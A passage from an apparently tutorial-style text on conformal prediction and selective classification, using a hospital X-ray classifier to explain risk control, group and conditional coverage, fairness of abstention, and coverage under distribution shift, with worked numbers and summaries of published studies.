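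With this many images, the choice of correction affects the permitted error only moderately. If the classifier answers 4,000 of the 5,000, fixed-sequence testing permits an observed error rate of up to about 14%, while dividing δ by 1,001 permits up to about 13%. The choice matters more when there are few labelled cases.

### When no threshold passes

When a classifier can't meet the target at any threshold, Learn then Test usually returns none. In that case, the hospital should not deploy the system with that target. It can collect more calibration images, accept a higher error rate or find a better classifier, but it can't tell from the empty result alone which of these would help.

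For example, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold that gives at least 20 answers, tests increasingly lenient thresholds, and stops at the first failure. With 20 answers and a δ of 10%, the Hoeffding margin in this procedure is 0.27, so the test cannot certify a target of 10% even if all 20 answers are right. Unless many answers tie for the highest scores, the test can stop before it reaches a threshold with enough data, so some of the failures may come from the starting point rather than from the model.

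The guarantee limits to 10% the probability that the procedure returns a threshold *and* that the threshold is bad. It doesn't ensure that 90% of the returned thresholds are good. Suppose many hospitals have classifiers whose true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold. Up to one in ten of them will get a certificate, and all of those certificates will be false. A hospital with independent evidence that its classifier is poor should therefore give a certificate less weight.

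### The limit on the answer rate

No choice of threshold can produce right answers that the classifier doesn't have, which is why even a perfect score would let the X-ray classifier answer only 84% of images with a 5% target. In general, let e be a classifier's error rate when it answers everything, α a target below e, and c the answer rate. If the system meets the target, the right answers make up at least (1 − α)c of all inputs, but the classifier is right on only 1 − e of them, so

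c ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − α).

For the X-ray classifier, a target of 1% lowers the limit on the answer rate only to 81%. Real answer rates fall much faster as the target tightens, because real confidence scores rank some mistakes above right answers. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 6.5%, so the limit with a 1% target was 94%, but the network actually answered only 79%.

The limit is most useful when a classifier is usually wrong. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use it to check whether a target is feasible before comparing confidence scores. They gave patients' clinical findings to eight small language models, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If one of these models answers 10% of those cases, at most 46% of its answers can be right, so no confidence score will reach a 50% target.

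Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because the confidence score must also separate right answers from wrong ones. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes, was right on 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases, so a score that separated them perfectly could have selected a tenth of the cases with no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues scored each case by the gap between Exomiser's two highest-ranked candidates, and the tool was right on 29.0% of the tenth selected this way.

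Liu and colleagues cite a recent "impossibility result" for conformal risk control, according to which any distribution-free method must abstain on a fixed fraction of inputs when the base risk is too high. The source is Kotte, who proves that if the average loss is μ and the largest possible loss is M, a system that meets a target α below μ must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(M − α)

of the inputs. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, this is the limit on the answer rate again, because 1 − (μ − α)/(1 − α) = (1 − μ)/(1 − α). Kotte describes the algebra as elementary and presents its main value as a test of whether a target is feasible.

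The general formula is useful for partial losses, where the minimum abstention rate depends on the largest loss. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 and the target is 0.1. If the largest loss is 1, the system must abstain on at least 11% of the inputs. If the largest loss is 0.5, it must abstain on at least 25%, because each abstention removes less loss. Kotte distinguishes two reasons why a system may have to abstain more often than this minimum. Too few inputs may have the largest loss, or the score may not rank the inputs by their loss.

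The derivation doesn't depend on how the system chooses its threshold, so the limit isn't a weakness of conformal methods, as the name "impossibility" might suggest. It holds even if the true distribution is known, and regardless of the number of calibration cases. The ways around it are to change the answers, by improving the predictor or returning sets, or to change the target.

### Choosing from a batch

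A hospital may want to decide which of the classifier's answers to use for a batch of new images. In 2022, Jin and Candès proposed a method that suits this task, for problems such as choosing which molecules to test in a search for drugs. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which here is the expected share of wrong answers among those the hospital uses, counted as zero if it uses none. In 2024, Gui and colleagues adapted the method to language models and similar systems and called it Conformal Alignment.

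For a new image with confidence score s, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration mistakes with a score of at least s)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means that the classifier rarely makes mistakes with a score this high. By exchangeability, the probability that the answer is wrong and also has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

The hospital then applies the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* to the m images in the batch. It finds the largest k for which at least k images have a p-value of at most kα/m, and uses the answers for those images. Suppose the batch has 200 images, α is 5%, and 140 of the images score above some threshold. Their p-values must be at most 140 × 0.05/200, or 0.035, so at most 34 calibration mistakes can score above the threshold. At that rate of 34 in 1,000 images, we would expect about 7 mistakes above the threshold in the batch of 200, which is 5% of the 140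 answers.

The permitted number of mistakes is much higher than the 27 in 700 answers that the binomial bound allows at 90% confidence, because the false discovery rate is an average over calibration sets and batches. The method also needs the whole batch before it can select any answers, so it suits overnight screening better than emergency X-rays.

The false discovery rate can differ sharply from the selective risk when a system gives few answers. Suppose a system gives no answers on nine days out of ten and one wrong answer on the tenth. Its false discovery rate is 10%, although all of its answers are wrong. Angelopoulos's average-loss condition for selective classification would rule this out because it compares the expected number of wrong answers with the expected number of answers.

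For a batch of one image, the false discovery rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. With a target of 5%, the method then permits 49 calibration mistakes. The hospital's classifier makes 48 mistakes on its top 750 images, so it could answer about three-quarters of the images and get about 6.4% of those answers wrong.

*Learn then Test* uses "false discovery rate" differently, to mean the average share of false labels in the set that a system returns for one photograph. A guarantee on that share doesn't limit how many of a hospital's selected answers are wrong.

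### Prediction sets for selected cases

The problem with single-finding sets can arise whenever a hospital shows radiologists the prediction sets for only some images, because the 90% guarantee may not hold for those images. The remedy is simple if the hospital fixes the selection rule in advance, for example by selecting every image with a confidence of at least 0.8. The hospital then calibrates using only the calibration images that pass the rule. If 600 images pass, the cutoff for 90% sets is the 541st smallest of their scores. A new image that passes the rule is exchangeable with those 600, so its set contains the true finding with a probability of at least 90%.

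Selecting the images whose original sets contain one finding is harder, because those sets depend on the calibration data. The hospital could use half of its calibration images to set the selection rule and the other half to compute a new cutoff for the selected images. But if the original sets were wrong 15% of the time, the new ones will have to be larger, and some will contain two findings. Recalibration restores the guarantee for the sets, but it can't make a single answer more accurate, which requires a stricter rule for when to answer.

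A selection rule may also compare new images with each other, for example by picking the 20 most confident images from each day's 200. Jin and Ren proposed a method for such rules in 2024. For each selected image, they calibrate only on the calibration images that the rule would have selected if they had swapped places with it. This preserves exchangeability, but it requires more computation and sometimes leaves a much smaller calibration set.

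Learn then Test can set the threshold for abstaining and the threshold for the size of the sets together, by testing pairs of values. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 calibration images. The system abstained on images that looked unlike the training data and returned prediction sets for the others. The targets were to abstain on at most 5% of ordinary images and to miss the true label in at most 1% of the sets returned, with a δ of 10%. The system also abstained on more than 99% of a collection of ImageNet photographs that it should not have answered. One of their testing procedures missed the targets in 10% of the random splits, the most the guarantee permits, so it was hardly more conservative than necessary.

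## Whether the guarantee holds for each group and each person

### What an average can hide

Suppose the hospital's 90% prediction sets contain the true finding for 92% of adults, who make up nine-tenths of its patients, and for 72% of children. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, yet the sets miss the true finding for more than one child in four. The guarantee would hold even if the sets missed it for every child, as long as they never missed it for an adult. A larger calibration set or a higher confidence level wouldn't help the children, because both concern only the average coverage over all patients.

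Stricter guarantees require the same set coverage within parts of the population.

| Guarantee | Requirement | For the hospital, with α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | 90% coverage over all patients |
| Group | the same, given that X belongs to G, for each listed group G | 90% for children and 90% for adults |
| Class-wise | the same, given that Y = y, for each answer y | 90% for patients with a collapsed lung, and for each other finding |
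| Individual | the same, given that X = x, for almost every input x | 90% for each patient, given everything in the image |

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguished eight notions of this kind and showed how to obtain the class-wise one, which matters most for rare findings. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the prediction sets could always omit it and still reach 98% coverage. To prevent this, the hospital computes a separate threshold for each finding, using only the calibration images that show it. With 20 collapsed lungs, the threshold for that finding is the 19th smallest of their scores. The hospital doesn't need to know what a new image shows, because it compares each candidate finding's score with the threshold for that finding.

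### Why a guarantee for each person is impossible

A patient would reasonably want the individual guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, recount that Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved it impossible to obtain in any useful form under three conditions:

- the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data;
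- the number of labelled cases is finite;
- the inputs are so detailed that no particular input has a positive probability.

When the answer is a number, a method with the individual guarantee must then give intervals of infinite expected length for almost every input. For the X-rays, it must include each of the five findings with a probability of at least 90% for almost every image. Returning all five findings with a probability of 90%, whatever the image, already meets this requirement. The hospital has never seen another image exactly like the new one, so without an assumption about how findings vary among similar images, its data can't exclude any finding.

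Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share w of the population, however anyone defines the group. If the target is 90% coverage and w is 10%, the hospital can meet it with 99% sets. Even if all the misses fell within one tenth of the patients, the sets would miss for only 10% of that tenth. But 99% sets can be much larger than 90% sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

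Their proof considers the tenth of patients whose true findings the sets are most likely to miss. The guarantee has to cover this group like any other, even though its definition depends on the outcomes. This is because sampling from the population is practically the same as sampling from a fixed list of its patients, if the list is so long that a random sample of 1,001 almost never includes anyone twice. Every image on the list is unique, so the image alone determines whether a patient belongs to the group. The sets must therefore contain the truth for 90% of the group, which limits the misses to about 1% of all patients. Returning empty sets at random relaxes this limit, but with α at 10% it can reduce the average size by at most a tenth.

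The theorem leaves several options open. The hospital could describe patients only by age band and sex, so that many patients share each description. It could also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which allows approximate individual coverage as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution. A good classifier may well come close to 90% coverage for most patients, although the hospital can't prove that it does.

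The most practical option is to choose the groups in advance and keep the collection simple. Barber and colleagues measure a collection's complexity by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of patients that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of similar patients, meaning everyone within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. If the features are the 50,000 pixels of an image, 1,000 labelled cases are far too few to beat the trivial solution. With five features, useful guarantees are possible once there are enough cases.

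### Thresholds for groups chosen in advance

The simplest way to make the guarantee hold for each listed group is *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which runs split conformal prediction separately in each group. The hospital would set the children's threshold from its 100 calibration images of children, and the adults' from the other 900. Each threshold is then based on fewer images, so the true set coverage varies more. If the hospital divided its 1,000 images among 40 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, a typical group would have 25 images, and its set coverage could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

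Requiring a confidence level raises the minimum further. For 90% confidence in 90% coverage, a group needs at least 22 calibration images, even if every set contains the true label. If the hospital wants that confidence for ten groups at once and divides δ equally among them, each group needs at least 44.

One way to limit the adjustment is to change the sets only for groups that need it. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) builds on a method of this kind by Zhou and Sesia, on the reasoning that bias tends to affect only a minority of subgroups. Another way is to accept a small difference between groups. For each label, the method in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) keeps the gap in set coverage between any two groups within a tolerance that the user chooses.

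Mondrian conformal prediction also requires that the groups don't overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. They start from the fact that exact individual coverage is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. Requiring this for every f is impossible, so they require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is the marginal guarantee. If it contains weighted sums of group memberships, the result is a guarantee for every listed group, including groups that overlap.

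The method replaces the single threshold q with a function g(x). For the groups "child", "adult", "female" and "male", a girl's threshold is the sum of one number for children and one for females. The method chooses these numbers to minimise a loss on the calibration scores and a trial value for the new patient's score. With α = 10%, a score above the threshold adds 0.9 times its distance from the threshold to the loss, and a score below adds 0.1 times its distance. If more than 10% of the girls and women had scores above their thresholds, raising the number for females would reduce the loss. At the minimum, 10% of the scores in every group are above their thresholds, apart from the effect of scores exactly at the threshold. Because the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, the same rate applies to the new patient in each group.

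Each group's set coverage is then at least 1 − α. If the scores vary continuously, it exceeds 1 − α by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) · (the group's share of the population)).

With four groups and 1,000 calibration images, the excess is at most 0.8 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the patients and 4 points for one that makes up a tenth. A randomised version has no excess. The guarantee covers girls as a separate group only if the hospital lists them. It is also an average over calibration sets, so it has no confidence level.

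Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 communities for calibration and a 90% target. Split conformal prediction reached the target only on average. The new method also reached it when they weighted communities by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. For features outside the exact guarantee, the method estimates how far coverage differs from the target. In this test, estimated coverage was too low in older communities and too high in those with high median incomes.

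### Equal coverage or equal set size

Giving every group the same set coverage can widen the difference in set size between groups. Suppose that, with a single threshold for both groups, children's sets average 2.0 findings and adults' sets average 1.6. Raising the children's coverage from 72% to 90% might increase their average to 3.1 findings, while the adults' sets would shrink slightly as their coverage fell from 92% to 90%. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, explain that this happens whenever one group is harder for the model than another. They note that an earlier study on medical data had the same result.

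They argue for equal set sizes instead, because in their randomised trials the sets improved people's accuracy more unevenly across groups when coverage was equalised. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also favours equal set size because it is more closely related to fair outcomes, but notes that it is still a rule about how to construct the sets. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) takes a middle course, keeping constraints on each group's coverage while reducing finer disparities within groups.

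The measure the hospital should equalise depends on how it uses the sets. The participants in the trials had to pick one answer, and a long list helps little with that. But if a doctor ignores every diagnosis outside the set, the main danger is that the set omits the correct one. Shrinking the children's sets to 1.6 findings would then equalise the sizes but omit the correct diagnosis for more children.

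### When abstention widens the gap

Abstention can also favour patients whom the classifier already serves well. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this on five datasets where a misleading clue usually goes with the right label. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, where the clue was a support device such as the chest tube that drains the fluid. The other tasks were to identify hair colour in photographs (with gender as the clue), tell waterbirds from landbirds (the background), detect toxic comments (a mention of Christianity) and judge whether one sentence implies another (negation words).

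Each combination of label and clue formed a group. The group with the lowest accuracy was usually one without the typical clue, such as patients with fluid but no device. These patients matter most clinically, because they may be undiagnosed and untreated. Jones and colleagues trained ordinary networks and used the softmax response to decide when to abstain.

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. On the sentence task, when the answer rate fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The error rate therefore fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next worst. On the hair-colour task, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more. The worst-group results on the other three datasets were mixed. Monte Carlo dropout produced similar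 patterns.

The researchers compared each network with an imaginary rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing which to keep. When the hospital's classifier answers 700 of 1,000 images, it keeps 665 of its 800 right answers and 35 of its 200 wrong ones. If it kept the same proportions in a group with 60% accuracy, accuracy on that group's answered images would rise to 88%. The real networks did substantially worse than the imaginary rule on their worst groups.

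To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues define the *margin* of an answer as its confidence score if the answer is right and minus that score if it is wrong, with a score of zero for a pure guess. With a threshold τ, the classifier abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ. The accuracy of its answers is then

P(margin ≥ τ) / (P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)).

They proved that if a group's margins have a symmetric, *left-log-concave* distribution, raising τ never lowers the group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more, and never raises it if it starts below 50%. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of the cumulative probability is concave up to the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. When a normal distribution is centred below zero, raising τ removes a larger share of the right answers than of the mistakes.

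Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.5 for nine-tenths of the patients and −0.5 for the rest. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Smaller group | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| All patients | 87% | 95% | 67% |

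A hospital that checked only the last row would conclude that abstention was working well.

Groups that start above 50% accuracy can also lose accuracy as the network abstains more. In the bird and X-ray data, the worst group started above 50%, and its accuracy rose at first and then fell. The theorem didn't apply because the group's margins were skewed towards confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues also proved that if two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the worse group never does better than it would under the imaginary group-blind rule.

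Separate thresholds can't solve this problem directly, because these groups depend on the true label, which nobody knows for a new patient. Jones and colleagues instead used *group DRO*, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss and needs group labels only during training. It made the groups' accuracies more similar before any abstention. Worst-group accuracy then generally rose with abstention at close to the rate of the group-blind rule, although small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray data. In the sentence task, accuracy still dropped for two groups when the model answered very few examples, but 17 of the 20 most confident examples there had wrong labels.

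### Accurate answers, but fewer of them

A selective predictor can be equally accurate on the cases it answers in every group and still answer far less often for one group. If the classifier is right on 60% of children's images and 82% of adults', a 5% error target in each group allows it to answer at most 63% of children's images and 87% of adults', even with a perfect confidence score. With real scores the gap could be wider. If the classifier answered 34 of 100 children's images and 666 of 900 adults', about two-thirds of the children would wait for a radiologist, compared with about a quarter of the adults.

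Whether this harms the children depends on how promptly and accurately a radiologist reads their images. If the images wait for days, the children bear most of the harm from keeping the hospital's error rate low. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal answer rates to future work. The hospital could lower the children's threshold until it answered 70% of their images, but at least 14% of those answers would be wrong. Only a classifier that is more accurate for children could improve both their answer rate and their error rate.

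### Abstention as a pretext

An institution could also cause unequal abstention on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long, demanding review until many give up, so regulators see few rejections.

To show this is feasible, the researchers built an attack called Mirage. The lender trains its model normally on most applicants, but for the targeted ones it trains the model towards nearly equal probabilities, with a small advantage ε for the right label. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the target is 60% for the right label and 40% for the other. The model's best guess stays right, but its confidence falls below the threshold for answering.

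In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, a group that made up about 2% of cases. Accuracy within this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the attack. A guarantee on the selective risk does not protect the group either, because it holds however poor the confidence scores are.

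The proposed audit checks whether the confidence scores are calibrated. A confidence score of 60% is suspicious if the model is right on 94% of the cases that receive it. The auditor sorts a reference set of cases into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin. Checking each bin separately matters when the targeted group is small, because the overall error can stay low. On the loan data, the attack raised the overall calibration error only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the error in the targeted bin was 11%. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows cryptographically that the scores come from the lender's model without revealing anything else about the model.

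The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger network that estimates age from photographs, it takes 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000. The audit also doesn't work if the reference set includes too few people from the targeted group, and a badly calibrated model can fail it even if its owner is honest. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further.

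A lender can pass the audit and still neglect a group. If it collects little data on the group, its model's predictions for those applicants may be genuinely uncertain, and the scores can be well calibrated while most of the group gets no answer. Regulators could detect both neglect and deliberate manipulation by requiring lenders to report the answer rate for each group, but they would need the calibration audit to tell the two apart.

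## When new inputs differ from the calibration data

Suppose the hospital gives its classifier to a second hospital, with the thresholds already set. The prediction sets still include every finding with a probability of at least 0.15. But the error rate at that threshold depends on the patients, and nobody has measured it on the new ones.

### Where the proofs depend on the data

The proof for split conformal prediction requires the new image's score to be equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the ranking. In conformal risk control, the same condition applies to the losses. The binomial bounds require the calibration images to be independent draws from the same distribution as future images. If images at the second hospital tend to be harder, these conditions fail, but the threshold does not change. The 90% confidence then applies only to the first hospital's error rate, and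 a larger calibration set would only make the estimate of that rate more precise. Anytime-valid control has the same limit.

New inputs can differ from the calibration data even without a move to a new setting. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested predictions of how long jet engines would last, based on repeated sensor readings. Calibrating on other readings from the training engines produced 95% intervals that contained the true value for only 90% of readings from new engines. Holding out whole engines for calibration raised this to 96%. Likewise, a hospital with several X-rays per patient should keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the calibration set.

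### Changes in inputs, labels and the relation between them

*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs, while the chance of each finding for a given image stays the same. In the earlier example, the sets contained the true finding for 92% of adults and 72% of children, and a tenth of the patients were children. If half of the second hospital's patients are children, set coverage falls from 90% to 82%. Selective risk can also change. If 3% of the answers for adults and 23% of those for children are wrong, selective risk is 5% when a tenth of the answered patients are children and 13% when half are.

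*Label shift* is a change in how common each finding is, while the images of each finding look the same. Suppose prediction sets contain the true finding for 41% of patients with a collapsed lung and 91% of everyone else. If collapsed lungs rise from 2% of cases to 20%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 81%.

The relation between images and findings can also change. For example, the second hospital's radiologists might use a smaller size cutoff for calling a heart enlarged. If this changes the correct label for 10% of images, set coverage could fall to 80% even if the images are the same.

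Separate thresholds for each group protect against some of these changes. If the hospital has a 90% coverage guarantee for children and a 90% guarantee for adults, a change in the proportion of children to adults alone can't push overall coverage below 90%. Separate thresholds for each finding protect against label shift in the same way. Neither method helps if the radiologists change their definitions of the findings.

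### Reweighting the calibration images

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found a correction that doesn't need separate thresholds. Imagine that someone shuffles the 1,001 images, so the hospital can see them all but doesn't know which one is new. If the images are exchangeable, each has a 1/1,001 chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the *likelihood ratio* w(x), which is how many times as common image x is at the second hospital as at the first. Each calibration image therefore gets the weight

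pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new image. The threshold becomes the smallest score q for which the calibration images with scores up to q have a total weight of at least 90%.

If only the share of children has changed, from 10% to 50%, each child's image has a ratio of 5 and each adult's a ratio of 0.56, so the 100 children together count as much as the 900 adults. The threshold rises until the sets reach 90% coverage on the new mix, perhaps 96% for adults and 84% for children.

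This correction makes the threshold less stable, because the threshold then depends heavily on a few images. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted images give a threshold about as reliable as one from 360 unweighted images.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage. When they made the test data favour some kinds of measurement, its coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the exact ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

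In practice, the hospital has to estimate the ratios. It can train a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart and use p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that an image comes from the second hospital. This requires images from the second hospital but no labels. Estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage in the wing test, which had only five input features. X-rays have thousands of pixels, so the estimates could be much worse. If the hospital knows that only the patients' ages have changed, it can avoid this by computing the ratios from age alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat label shift the same way, with ratios for the findings instead of the images.

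Reweighting can't replace missing data. Suppose only four of the 1,000 calibration images show infants, but half of the second hospital's patients are infants. A new infant's image then has a ratio of 125 and gets 11% of the total weight. The calibration images have the other 89%, which is less than the required 90%, so the set includes all five findings.

The weighted guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. One way to add a confidence level is to keep each calibration image with a probability proportional to its ratio, which leaves a random sample of the new mix. The hospital would keep all 100 children and about 100 of the 900 adults. For 90% confidence in 90% coverage, the exact binomial bound then allows 14 misses in 200 images, compared with 87 in the original 1,000. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares this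 approach with two others, including running the weighted method at a stricter level, and identifies when each gives the narrowest valid sets.

### Weights for an unknown change

Sometimes the hospital expects its images to change but can't estimate a ratio. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let it choose weights in advance, for example by giving the latest calibration image a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. They proved that

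set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the weight wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of cases changes when the new case and case i swap places. It is the largest difference this makes to the probability of any event. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so the weights cost nothing in guaranteed coverage. The bound also holds if dᵢ compares only the scores, so a change in the images that doesn't affect the scores does no harm.

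If the hospital replaced its scanner k images ago, the cases are independent, and each image is weighted 0.99 times as much as the next newer one, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 images, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless, but only 5 points after 300. Faster-decaying weights would reduce the old scanner's influence sooner, but they would also lower the effective sample size, which even with 0.99 can never exceed about 200, however many images the hospital collects.

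Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with two abrupt changes and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 83.5% coverage. Weighting the scores raised coverage to 88.4% but increased the average interval width from 5.99 to 6.83. When they also fitted the regression model mainly to recent cases, coverage reached 90.6% and the average width fell to 4.13.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching bound for other losses, provided they are bounded and never rise as the sets grow. It also suggests choosing weights that keep the bound small without relying on too few cases. For a steady drift, this leads to the same exponential decay.

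The hospital usually doesn't know the distances, so it has to judge whether the loss of coverage is likely to be small. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data don't resemble the old data at all.

### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

If the hospital learns the correct finding soon after each prediction, it can correct the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a level αₜ that changes after every case:

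αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true finding and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With their step size of 0.005 and a target of 10%, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over five images, the level might change as follows.

| Image | Level αₜ | Does the set contain the true finding? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | yes | 0.1005 |
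| 2 | 0.1005 | no | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | no | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | yes | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | yes | 0.0925 |

For the sixth image, the threshold is the 909th smallest calibration score instead of the 901st, so the set may be slightly larger.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. If the level falls below 0, the sets include every finding, so they can't miss and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the sets are empty, so they always miss and the level falls. The level therefore can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, which forces the share of misses toward the 10% target over time. If the level starts at 0.1, the share of misses among the first T images differs from 10% by at most 181/T.

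This guarantee is weak for a single hospital, because the bound is still 18 percentage points after 1,000 images and takes 18,100 images to fall to one point. It also limits only the long-run frequency of misses, so the sets could miss on every child's image for a month if misses were rare enough later. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes set sizes vary more.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Intervals with a fixed level failed for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows and performed well for all 12 stocks. The method suits stock prices because each day's true value becomes available without anyone having to label it. An X-ray classifier would save little work if a radiologist had to label every image. The hospital could label a random tenth of the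 images and update only on those, but the method would then adapt about ten times more slowly.

Later work has tried to improve performance over shorter periods. The 2021 analysis had a short-term bound, but it assumed a known amount of shift, a particular random process behind the data and a fixed model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these three assumptions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method builds its sets so that they adapt faster. It keeps the same update rule, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

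### Tests with increasing shift

An early test showed that abstention works less well when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of their test questions came from the same dataset and half from another, such as one about news articles. When the model abstained based on its softmax response, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A small separate model, trained on the original data and a third dataset to predict the first model's mistakes, raised this to 56%. A confidence score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%.

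The softmax response did about as well as the separate model when all the questions came from one source. It failed on the mixture because no single threshold suited both kinds of question. At a score of 0.6, BERT was right on about 80% of the familiar questions and 45% of the unfamiliar ones. BERT is long out of date. Kamath and colleagues also read the answer rates from the test results, so the experiment doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would have kept the accuracy at 80%.

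A recent engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven datasets, using 95% intervals. In a *soft shift*, the new cases were concentrated at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the old ones. In a *hard shift*, the new cases fell outside the range or categories in the training data, such as concrete older than any the model had seen or a new kind of engine fault. Average coverage for four of the methods was as follows.

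| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group under soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| The same with estimated likelihood ratios | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |

Reweighting worked well under the soft shift, where its assumptions mostly held, but it needed enough data. On the three smallest datasets, where the effective sample size was between 7 and 38, it returned an infinite interval for 26% to 76% of cases, which amounts to abstaining. Better estimates of the ratios wouldn't have reduced the abstentions, because the method abstained slightly more often with the exact ratios.

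Under the hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average. Abstaining was sensible when the new cases lay outside the range of the old data, but the few answers it gave could still be poor. For the old concrete, it answered about eight cases per run and covered 67% of them. The other 11 methods always answered, and their average coverage ranged from 40% to 75%. The method that reached 75% gave intervals with an average width of two-thirds of the target's range.

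One difficult shift involved a roadside pollution sensor that was calibrated before December and used through the winter. Its readings looked much the same, but their relation to the true carbon monoxide level changed. One method's monthly coverage was between 69% and 74% from December to March. The weighted method answered 32% of the cases in those months and covered 95% of those it answered, but this coverage wasn't guaranteed. Likelihood ratios compare only the inputs, so they can't detect or correct a change in how inputs relate to the true values.

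Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the methods under the hard shift, and seven datasets are too few to rank them. Settings that did better on held-out training data also tended to do better under the soft shift, but this correlation almost vanished under the hard shift, so better tuning on that data wasn't a solution either.

### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

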